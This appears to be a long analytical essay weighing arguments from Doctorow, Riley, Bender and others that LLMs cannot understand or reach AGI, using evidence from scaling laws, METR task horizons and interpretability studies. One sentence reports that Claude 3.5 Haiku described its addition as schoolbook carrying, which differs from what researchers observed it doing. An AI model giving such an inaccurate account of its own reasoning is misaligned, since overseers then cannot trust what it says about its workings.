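Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof is flawed because it changes the meaning of *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behavior, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The contradiction arises only if the learning method works on every such distribution, including ones produced by a cryptographic scrambling function that resemble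 nothing people do. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior, which is highly structured. Chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Her method could therefore succeed on human behavior without helping to solve the puzzle.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out tasks that machines can already do. Its steps work equally well if "human behavior" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, yet neural networks have classified ImageNet photographs successfully since 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. The proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

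Repairing the argument would be difficult, because someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and then show that it in particular is hard to learn. Showing that one part of it is hard to learn would not be enough. For example, people can encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the results without the key, but nobody needs a machine that can. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behavior is learnable, only that the question remains open.

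His objection defeats the proof as published. Even a repaired version would not rule out AGI, because it would concern how closely a machine can imitate people. A machine can outperform people without imitating them, as chess programs do against human champions.

### Scaling laws

If nobody has established a limit, the next question is whether there is positive evidence of a path. Proponents often begin with scaling laws, measured regularities that link a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their errors:

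*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average error on the next token, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is now the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the error that scaling cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-analyzed the data and got somewhat different constants but a curve of the same shape.

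For a model with one billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 2.58 (1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54). Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes about a hundred times as much computation and lowers the error to about 2.13 (1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28). This halves the removable part of the error, which is everything above 1.69. The probability the model typically gives to the token that actually came next rises from about 7.6% to 11.9%, and could never go above 18.5%.

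Regularity like this is useful to a company deciding whether to spend a hundred times as much. It also counts against the idea that progress with neural networks has been a series of lucky tricks. But the law describes prediction error averaged over every token, so it is uncertain whether a lower error will bring new abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on doing long division correctly. A model that raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 99% has learned long division, but its average error falls by less than 0.0005. A much larger fall could come entirely from better guesses about names and punctuation.

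Tests can make a steady improvement look like the sudden appearance of a skill. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 35% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues cite research on this effect when they dismiss many claims about abilities that emerge with scale. Their criticism is fair to anyone who infers a sudden change inside the model, but the improvement is still useful to someone who needs all ten digits.

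### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures abilities more directly. For a study published in March 2025, it assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a skilled person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Paid experts did the tasks to establish how long each takes. METR then ran AI models on them and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

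Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, up from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019. Over those six years, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have been just under three hours by early 2026. In February 2026, METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, but even 6 hours is well above the old trend.

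The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results roughly fit a rule in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula in another form. Under this rule, a model with a one-hour horizon would finish an eight-hour task only once in 256 attempts, and one with a 14.5-hour horizon would finish it about 68% of the time. Errors can therefore accumulate as LeCun described while models become able to finish longer tasks.

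A time horizon of 14.5 hours doesn't show that a model can replace an employee for two days. Half of the attempts fail at that length, and the horizon for 80% success is much shorter, at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, whereas real work is messier. When METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects, 38% of its solutions passed the automatic tests, but none was good enough for the project to accept without further work. METR's experts were also new to the code they worked on, which made them slower than the people who maintain it.

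Someone who accepts the first-step fallacy argument can add that a climber's height in a tree is also measurable. A rising line shows progress along that line, and AGI may not be on it. This logic is correct. However, a climber eventually reaches the top of the tree, and Dreyfus took diminishing returns as the sign of a discontinuity. METR's figures show the opposite, since the horizon's growth sped up between 2019 and early 2026. Skeptics who borrow his argument have to explain why this sign has not appeared, or say where they expect it.

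### Whether the horse stayed a horse

Proponents also reply that developers have done more than make their models bigger. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers during post-training. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers also let them search the web, run programs and read the results.

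The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear example in January 2025. The company took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it by reinforcement learning, without giving it any worked solutions written for that training. The model's score on a US high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to spend longer on hard problems and recheck its steps, although nobody had programmed it to.

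It is not clear that reinforcement learning gives language models fundamentally new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to choose lines of reasoning they could already produce. This is consistent with Doctorow's view that improving current models will not lead to general intelligence.

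But a new ability is harder to distinguish from a more reliable old one when tasks are long. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right once in 200 attempts, it would have to try the whole job about 10²³ times to expect one success, unless it had a way to check each step. Training that makes every step nearly certain would let the model do a job that it could not do in practice before.

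When a model writes and runs a short program as a tool, it uses the explicit rules and variables that Marcus said neural networks needed. In July 2025, Marcus argued that the success of such systems vindicated him. Proponents of LLMs can instead credit the models for learning to use tools. Both sides largely agree that the tools helped, but they disagree about who predicted this.

If the horse in Doctorow's comparison stands only for next-token prediction on ever more text, he may well be right that it would never have reached AGI, but companies no longer rely on that method alone. If it stands for machine learning in general, his claim covers today's systems, but also any future system that learns from data, rewards or experience, with whatever memory and tools its builders attach. The claim that no such system could ever be generally intelligent is much bolder, and the comparison with horses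 gives no reason to believe it.

### What researchers have said about scaling

Surveys show the same ambiguity. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 researchers in language processing whether scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Only 17% agreed, though respondents had guessed that 47% would. But 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step toward AGI. Many of them evidently thought that the field had made real progress but that scaling alone would not be enough, a consistent position close to LeCun's.

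The AI Now Institute cites a survey in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey appeared in March 2025 as part of a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and about two thirds of its 475 respondents worked at universities. It is good evidence that skepticism about scaling was mainstream among academics at the time, and it counts against company heads who present AGI as achievable with enough spending. It is weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026, because the best models at the time of the survey could manage tasks of about an hour, and the question did not specify whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools.

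## Whether a system trained to predict the next word can understand

Doctorow has another reason for dismissing current methods, which he usually compresses into a nickname. In his December 2025 speech, Doctorow called an LLM a "spicy autocomplete machine" as well as a word-guessing program. An earlier post on his blog, Pluralistic, credits the podcast *Trashfuture* with the case for seeing ChatGPT as a sophisticated autocomplete. Written out in full, the argument is:

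1. Developers train an LLM only to predict words.
2. A system that learns only to predict words acquires nothing but statistics about words.
3. Statistics about words are not understanding.
4. So an LLM does not understand anything.

If this is right, LLMs should fail whenever a task departs from familiar text, and AGI will need some other method.

### The octopus and the parrot

The academic version of the argument is older than ChatGPT. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) treats meaning as a link between language and something outside it, namely the intentions that people use expressions to convey. To understand is to get from an expression to the intention behind it. When someone says "Open the window!", a listener who understands knows what the speaker wants to happen in the room. A model trained only on text is given a vast number of expressions but no intentions, so it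 has nothing from which to learn how they pair up.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then O cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

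While A chats about her day, she does not notice the deception. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He avoids detection by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Then an angry bear chases A, and she asks for help making a weapon from the only things she has, a couple of sticks. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

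The story adapts John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. Searle accepted that the answers could be perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system that learns only from text would fail a sensitive enough test. Part of their argument is therefore testable, and they tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. When they asked it about the bear, one reply was to punch the animal with a stick and run to the store. Its completions of "Three plus five equals" were seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that this sum was too hard for GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

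The prediction about sums failed within months. In 2020 GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, got nearly every two-digit addition problem right and about 80% of three-digit ones when the prompt included a few examples. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 was not simply looking up the answers.

A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers supply the coherence, because people cannot help looking for an intention behind fluent words. The paper is mostly about the harm this can do. One of its examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine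 translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, drew its evidence that models lacked understanding from systems like BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of comprehending arguments until researchers added altered versions of the questions that negated one part of the original. Its score then fell to chance, because it had been relying on telltale words. This was good evidence about BERT, but the paper also says that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". That claim is about what is inside every language model, so no test of BERT could establish it.

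In February 2026, Riley defended the label in *In defense of stochastic parrots*. He says that a model in training keeps a "statistical word ledger" of its right and wrong guesses and later consults it to answer a user. He thinks "stochastic" describes this procedure almost perfectly and "parrot" fits because no conscious creature is doing the talking. He also tells fellow skeptics to stop denying that LLMs are useful. In his view, the models' usefulness is the problem, especially in schools, where they spare students the effort that learning requires. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected to his account of what they had meant in the parrot paper, and he corrected part of it.

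Riley calls his account "overly simplistic yet defensible", but the ledger of past guesses is hard to defend. In his example, a user asks, "What is a splurge minus a gibbons?" No such ledger has an entry for that question, so something else has to produce the answer.

### Memorizing sums and learning to add

Bender and Koller reject the reply that, with enough text, O could keep giving sensible answers without learning meaning. They argue that people always have new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". They assume that a system without access to meaning can only memorize.

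There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. If a body of text contains the sums of a million different pairs, a system that memorizes them all can answer 1% of randomly chosen addition questions, or about 2% if it also knows that the order of the numbers does not matter.

For every other pair it has to guess. If it has learned only how often each total comes up, its average error, in the −log *p* measure used to train LLMs, is about 9.7, equivalent to giving the right total a probability of about one in 16,500. If rules of thumb narrow the total down to a range of a hundred, its error falls to about 4.6, and if they also give the last digit, to about 2.3. To reach an error of 0.01, it has to give the right total a probability of 99%.

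If the sum 4,817 + 2,956 never appears in the text, only the rule that governs the sums that do appear connects it with 7,773. A system with an error of 0.01 across the 99 million unseen pairs is therefore adding, whatever its internal workings. Next-token prediction favors this because most of the sums in a large body of text are new to the model, and memorized answers do little to reduce its error on them.

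A network that sees the same sums over and over may just memorize them instead of learning to add. Neel Nanda and colleagues observed both in a 2023 experiment. They trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 2 makes 1, and showed it 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorized those pairs and did badly on the rest. After many more passes through the same examples, it got nearly all the unseen pairs right too. The researchers analyzed its weights and found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles using trigonometry.

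In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is not what the researchers saw it doing.

These cases show that "statistics about words" can mean two things. It can mean a record of which words tend to follow which, but a system trained only to predict words can acquire more than that, so the argument's second premise would be false. It can also mean anything a system computes to get the right probabilities. The second premise would then be true, but these "statistics" would include addition. It is no longer obvious that such statistics fall short of understanding, so the third premise would need a separate argument.

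Arithmetic is a favorable case for learning from text because written sums show the whole structure of addition, whereas text about coconuts leaves a lot out. A reader who had always lacked senses might learn that coconuts are hard, grow on palms and make good ammunition, and even work out what happens to a catapult when the rope snaps, but could not pick out a coconut in a photograph. The octopus story is still persuasive here, though less than it seems, because O hears only two people's small talk, while an LLM is trained on descriptions of nearly everything.

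### What post-training adds

Journalist Kelsey Piper disputes the first premise, that developers train LLMs only to predict words. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she writes that prediction is just the first stage of training, and that "stochastic parrot" described models that had little training beyond it. She ran one such model, the original GPT-2, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the text as if it were mid-sentence, describing a president who resigned under fire and was elected to Congress in 1887. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it treated the instruction as part of a document and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her letters. Today's chatbots name the president and try to write in iambic pentameter.

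The contrast is real, but as Piper partly admits, it is partly due to comparing a weak old model with strong new ones. Her other example, that LLMs can write surprising text on request, is less convincing as evidence that they do more than produce the most likely next word. After such a request, surprising words are the likely continuation, so a good enough pure predictor could write them too.

A reader commenting on The Argument's article insisted that every LLM is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader wrote that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is already in the model before then. This account of later training is probably right, and it counts against Piper's statement that almost all of the intelligent behavior comes from post-training. But "predictor" is a misleading word for a model that has learned in later training to favor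 outputs that scored well.

Post-training also matters for a reason Piper does not mention. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only from the form of language. They wrote that a model might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations marked with whether the speakers succeeded in communicating. They also accepted that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of the programming language Java from code that included tests with inputs and expected outputs, if its developers had equipped it to interpret those tests.

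Developers now use all of these. They train models on images as well as text. People rate answers by whether they got what they asked for, which is evidence about the intention behind a request. Coding models run their programs and receive the results. By Bender and Koller's own criteria, then, the octopus argument does not rule out understanding in the leading systems of 2026. Someone could still object that this connection to the world is limited, and for many subjects it is. Running programs, for example, gives a model no experience of lifting objects. But how much connection is enough is a matter of degree, and the original argument was about systems with no connection at all.

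Riley anticipated objections about newer training methods in a footnote. He grants that some of these methods have improved models in ways he would not have predicted, but maintains that an LLM's input and output are still language. This is mostly true of chatbots, but it doesn't rule out understanding, since A and B also communicated only in language, by telegraph, and understood each other.

### Training goals and what they produce

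Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks Piper's reply concedes too much, since skeptics can say the later stages are extra layers on top of a word predictor. He instead disputes the second premise, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that skeptics confuse what a process selects for with what the resulting system does. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person solving a math problem need not be thinking about either. Similarly, next-token prediction shapes a network, but the network's internal steps need not be about which tokens commonly follow which.

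This reasoning is sound, and one example is enough to establish it, but it shows only that the training goal doesn't determine the mechanism. Evolution also selected tapeworms for survival and reproduction, and they do no mathematics. So the comparison shows that "cannot understand" doesn't follow from "trained to predict words", but it gives no reason to think that an LLM does understand.

Alexander admits that the comparison is "slightly off" because it matches the wrong levels. Evolution designed the brain's ways of learning, so its counterpart is the AI company, which designs the training method and wants to make money. The counterpart of next-token prediction is how the brain learns within a single lifetime. For this he relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Someone who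 meets a tiger, for example, uses what they know about tigers to predict that it will pounce.

Alexander calls this a "very close (not exact)" analogue, but the differences are larger than that suggests. Predictive coding is influential, but neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the brain it explains. Brains also learn from pleasure and pain, which resembles post-training more than next-token prediction. Someone watching a tiger pounce observes the event directly, while a language model learns about it from a writer who chose what to mention and may have been mistaken. A child can also test a prediction by pushing a cup off the table, which a model cannot do while reading text in its first stage of training.

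Altman made a comparison of this kind in 2022, when he tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". Bender (2026) objects to such comparisons in general, arguing in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* that people have always described the mind in terms of the latest technology. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano, and twentieth-century scientists compared it to telephone wiring. The computer is the current favorite, but that does not make the comparison true.

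That is a good reason to distrust the part of Alexander's argument about the brain, but it does not affect the rest. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock illustrates the same point about goals and mechanisms without relying on a theory of the brain.

### Looking inside the networks

Bender also argues, reasonably, that anyone who claims LLMs can reason needs a theory of how the system produces its right answers, not just test scores. Without one, testers may be projecting reasoning onto a machine that models "the distribution of word forms in text". Several groups of researchers have tried to develop such a theory by examining networks directly.

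Kenneth Li and colleagues published the best-known study in 2022. It used Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any enemy discs they trap. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so a player has to keep track of every disc's color as the game goes on. The researchers trained a network on 20 million randomly generated games, each recorded as a list of moves. They gave it no rules or picture of the board and trained it only to predict the next move.

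The model's top-ranked move was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. To check that it had not memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On those games, the copy's top-ranked move was illegal about twice in 10,000 predictions.

Next they looked for the board in the network's internal activity. They trained a probe, a small separate program that uses this activity to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time on an untrained network. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that an even simpler probe works if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than its color.

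A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity as though one disc had flipped. They left the list of moves alone and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of mistakes from about 2.7 to about 0.1, and it worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The network was therefore using its internal board to predict moves, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that text prediction cannot produce "any model of the world".

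That network was small and its world was simple, but Anthropic's researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in commercial models. In the 2025 study that examined addition, they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a rhyming second line. Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model produced the first word of that line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green". So although the model produces one word at a time, it had selected a word to end the line in advance and wrote the rest to fit. The researchers said that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so nobody knows how typical this is.

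Later that year they studied how Claude predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Alexander points out that a line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. The model has to keep track of how many characters it has used on the current line. It represents the count as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions. A separate internal signal for each position would take a hundred dimensions for a hundred-character line, and a single signal that grew steadily would be too imprecise. The network rotates this curve against another one for the length of the line to work out how much room is left. Claude is therefore counting, which a table of common word sequences could not do. This does not make it conscious of counting, and Alexander does not claim that it does.

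### Maps with impossible streets

Other studies support the critics more strongly. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time but did not appear to have learned the city's layout accurately. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that do not exist, some at physically impossible angles or passing over other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets and forced detours, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

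The following year Vafa and others trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their future positions well. They then trained it further to output the force acting on each planet, but the forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The law that best fitted them was nonsense, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning what causes them.

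Later research complicates even the Othello result. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and three other researchers concluded that the network works out the board using many separate rules of thumb, such as treating a square as empty if no move has named it yet. Vafa's team tested whether Othello networks recognized that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network trained on random games mostly did, but one trained on championship games did not, probably because experts play a much narrower range of moves.

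Anthropic's researchers could also make Claude's line-counting mechanism mismeasure the length of a line by inserting the characters "@@", which have a special use in files that record changes to computer code.

Together, these points support a weaker version of the skeptics' claim, that low prediction error on ordinary cases does not guarantee an accurate model of the world. A set of shortcuts can predict ordinary cases almost as well, and its flaws may go unnoticed until something unusual happens, such as a street closure. In the addition example, a system that got the rough size and last digit of every total right would look impressive but still give the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Near-zero error on unseen sums would rule out that system, but real tasks seldom have such a clear test.

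The results from Vafa's taxi networks do not establish that LLMs have no world model at all. People's internal models are patchy too. Many Londoners picture their city more from the Underground map than from its streets, and they get lost when a station closes. But a lost person can look around and correct the picture, which the taxi networks had no way to do. The networks were also small, and each learned from a single kind of data. They are therefore better evidence of how prediction can go wrong than of how often it does in a system trained on text about maps, physics and detours.

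### Whether LLMs know what a chess board is

Doctorow told Jacobin in October 2026 that earlier AI programmers began by building a software model of the chess board, the pieces and the rules, whereas an LLM gets only examples. As a result, he said, LLMs "don't know what a chess board is" and will sometimes put a piece on a square where they already have one. He said an LLM draws its guesses from an array that relates every chess move in its training data to every other.

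An array like that could not play for long, because which moves are legal depends on where the pieces are, and that depends on the whole game so far rather than on how any two moves are related. For example, if each player moves a knight out and then back, four moves have gone by, but the board and the legal moves are the same as at the start. Memorizing whole games would not help much either. There are about 69 trillion possible sequences after five moves by each player, so an ordinary game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded.

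In 2024 Karvonen trained a network with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the written records of millions of chess games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It played at a rating of about 1,300, an average amateur's level, and about 99.8% of its moves were legal. A simple probe could read the contents of more than 99% of the squares from the network's internal activity. When Karvonen altered this internal representation of the board, the network's moves mostly followed the change.

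This network kept track of the board, and it still made the mistake Doctorow describes. If 99.8% of a player's moves are legal, about one 40-move game in thirteen will contain an illegal one. One would therefore expect a system that tracks the board imperfectly to move onto an occupied square occasionally, and a system that doesn't track it at all to make illegal moves in almost every game.

General-purpose LLMs have a more uneven record at chess than Karvonen's specialized chess network. In 2023 the computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that a version of GPT-3.5 played at a rating of about 1,750, well above most casual players, but it attempted an illegal move in about 16% of its games. Many newer chatbots played worse, perhaps because their developers had other priorities. At a tournament for LLMs in August 2025, the Chinese model Kimi K2 lost all four of its games against OpenAI's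 o3 within eight moves because it failed to produce legal moves in the attempts allowed. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen estimated the rating of o3, which won the tournament, at about 1,200.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-5 failed to write moves in an acceptable form at a rate of 0.07% with moderate reasoning and 0.67% with minimal reasoning, while the rate for Claude Opus was 14.4%. These figures exclude moves that were written correctly but broke the rules, so total rates of illegal moves would be higher. A raw count of failures can also mislead, since a model may track the pieces correctly and still get the notation wrong.

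Better tests use direct questions about the board. *ChessArena* (2025) gives a model a position and a square, and the model must name the piece there and list all its legal moves, including in cases where there are none. *LLM CHESS* (2025) has models play whole games, first against an opponent that moves at random and then, if they do well enough, against a chess engine. A model must checkmate its opponent to win, so a good opening is not enough.

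*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test with 500 impossible chess positions, such as ones with two white kings or a white pawn on the first rank. The model should notice the problem and decline to say who is winning. The test is meant to separate a grasp of the rules from familiarity with how positions usually look. It only partly does so, because a program scattered many of the pieces at random and 369 of the positions break the rules in more than one way. A model could reject many of them just for looking strange. A harder test would make one small, illegal change to a position from a real game.

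Doctorow is right that LLMs have made the error he mentions and that a conventional chess program, which checks every move against the rules, does not make it. But the error is weak evidence for his explanation. An LLM that plays from a list of moves is like a person playing blindfold, who hears each move and has to remember where the pieces are. Most amateurs who try this soon move a piece onto a square that one of their own pieces already occupies, even though they know what a chess board is.

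## Whether thought without language, or consciousness, is missing

Riley's best-known argument against AGI comes from neuroscience. In "Large language mistake", an essay that The Verge published in November 2025, he wrote that human thinking is mostly independent of language. He concluded, in a passage that Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes, that "we have little reason to believe ever more sophisticated modeling of language" will match or surpass human intelligence. His argument has two premises:

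1. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
2. LLMs are models of language.
3. So better LLMs give little reason to expect machines that think.

LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and a US federal court cited it within days. These details come from *The Larger Language Mistake* by rollofthedice2, a blogger who disagrees with the essay.

### Language and thought in the brain

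Riley takes his first premise from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of two decades of research. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, locates a volunteer's language areas by scanning their brain while they read sentences and then while they read something similar but meaningless, such as a list of made-up words. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the "language network", which is mostly on the left side of the brain.

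Volunteers in the scanner then do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or work out what somebody else believes. The language network stays mostly inactive during these tasks. A different network handles mathematics, logic and code, and another handles reasoning about other people's minds.

A brain scan shows which areas are active during a task, but not whether a person could manage without the others. To find that out, researchers study people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people who keep only a handful of words can still play chess, do sums and reason about cause and effect, according to Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have an intellectual disability but close to typical language.

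Lupyan et al. (2026) dispute this reading of the evidence in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* They cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on nonverbal reasoning and had trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in color. But strokes that damage language areas often damage neighboring areas too, so some patients will have trouble with both language and reasoning. A few patients who reason well without language are enough to show that an adult can reason without it.

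However, most of these patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Someone who can still do long division after a stroke probably learned it from a teacher's explanation. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that deaf children who grow up without a sign language fall behind in some kinds of reasoning, though they can still learn mathematics and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. The findings are therefore strong evidence that a mature brain can think without language, but we can learn much less from them about how many of its ideas it first got through language. That question matters more for LLMs, which get most of their ideas from text.

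### From brains to machines

Riley's conclusion does not follow even if the first premise is right. People can learn chess without books, but that does not show that nobody can learn chess from a book. Similarly, a machine might learn to think from language even though people can think without it.

The evidence about fluent people who reason poorly supports Riley's argument more, because it shows that good language doesn't guarantee good thinking. In June 2024 the linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times that fluent text "may or may not have coherent underlying thought", and he suspected that systems like ChatGPT were imitating the brain's language network but falling short on reasoning. This is a good reason to test a model's reasoning separately from its prose, but it doesn't predict the result. Mahowald and colleagues also pointed out that language conveys much of what people know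 about science and everyday life, so a model can learn some of it from text.

rollofthedice2 makes a similar point in reply to Riley: two abilities can use separate parts of the brain without the information in them being separate. Fedorenko and colleagues wrote that language "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought, and a reflection preserves some of the structure of what it reflects. This is the best part of the reply, but it establishes only that text contains traces of reasoning, not that training recovers the reasoning. The blogger's own demonstration is weak. Claude worked out that a paper was about image or video compression even though its author had replaced every content word with "chicken". This was a single conversation, and the paper is a famous parody that Claude may have met in training.

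Whether Riley is right about machines depends on what an LLM contains. Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025) compares the brain's language network to an LLM. Fedorenko calls the network "a glorified parser" and says all the interesting thinking happens outside it. If an LLM had only the equivalent of this network, Riley's second premise would be a serious problem for proponents.

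In August 2026 Fedorenko and three colleagues at MIT published evidence that LLMs have more than that. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and looked for the artificial neurons responsible for the change in answer. They then disrupted the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task and measured the effect on the other tasks.

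Disrupting the neurons for a language task reduced accuracy on other language tasks by an average of 20.4%, but by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. The models made grammatical mistakes while mostly reasoning as well as before. When the researchers disrupted the neurons for physical reasoning instead, the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This resembles the double separation that Fedorenko found in people. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, had distinct neurons for language but no separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning.

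This is awkward for Riley, who wrote that taking language away from an LLM leaves "literally nothing at all". Han and colleagues removed only part of it, so they did not create the equivalent of severe aphasia. They also used only short problems that the models could already solve, so the study does not show how well LLMs reason about hard or unfamiliar questions. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes grammar as only partly separate from other abilities inside LLMs, citing earlier work on the models' circuits. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with Riley's statement that LLMs "emulate the communicative function of language" and nothing else.

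Riley also uses "language" in two senses. In the neuroscience, the word covers languages like English or Japanese but not mathematics or computer code. An LLM is a model of language only in a much broader sense, since its training text includes huge amounts of mathematics and code. By Fedorenko's classification, a model that learns to predict the output of a program is learning something other than language.

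Even the broader sense leaves out the images and test results that current models also learn from. In a follow-up that rollofthedice2 quotes, Riley wrote that he was claiming only that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" for the omniscient machines that the companies promise. Many proponents could agree with this narrower claim.

### Consciousness and the ability to act

Doctorow argues from consciousness instead. In his 2026 book, he writes that a conscious being is not a word-guessing app with more words and more computing power, then immediately denies that more processors and training data will make a superintelligence. The first claim may well be true, but the second follows from it only if a superintelligence has to be conscious.

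Intelligence, understanding, consciousness and agency are easy to confuse. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for AGI, is the ability to solve a wide range of problems. Understanding a subject means knowing how it works well enough to deal with new questions about it. Consciousness means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. Agency means acting in pursuit of goals.

These properties do not always go together. A newborn baby is conscious but understands very little. A chess program can beat any human player, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. Some definitions of thinking leave out experience. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport discusses one that the writer James Somers uses, in which thinking means using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen. A machine could meet that definition without feeling anything.

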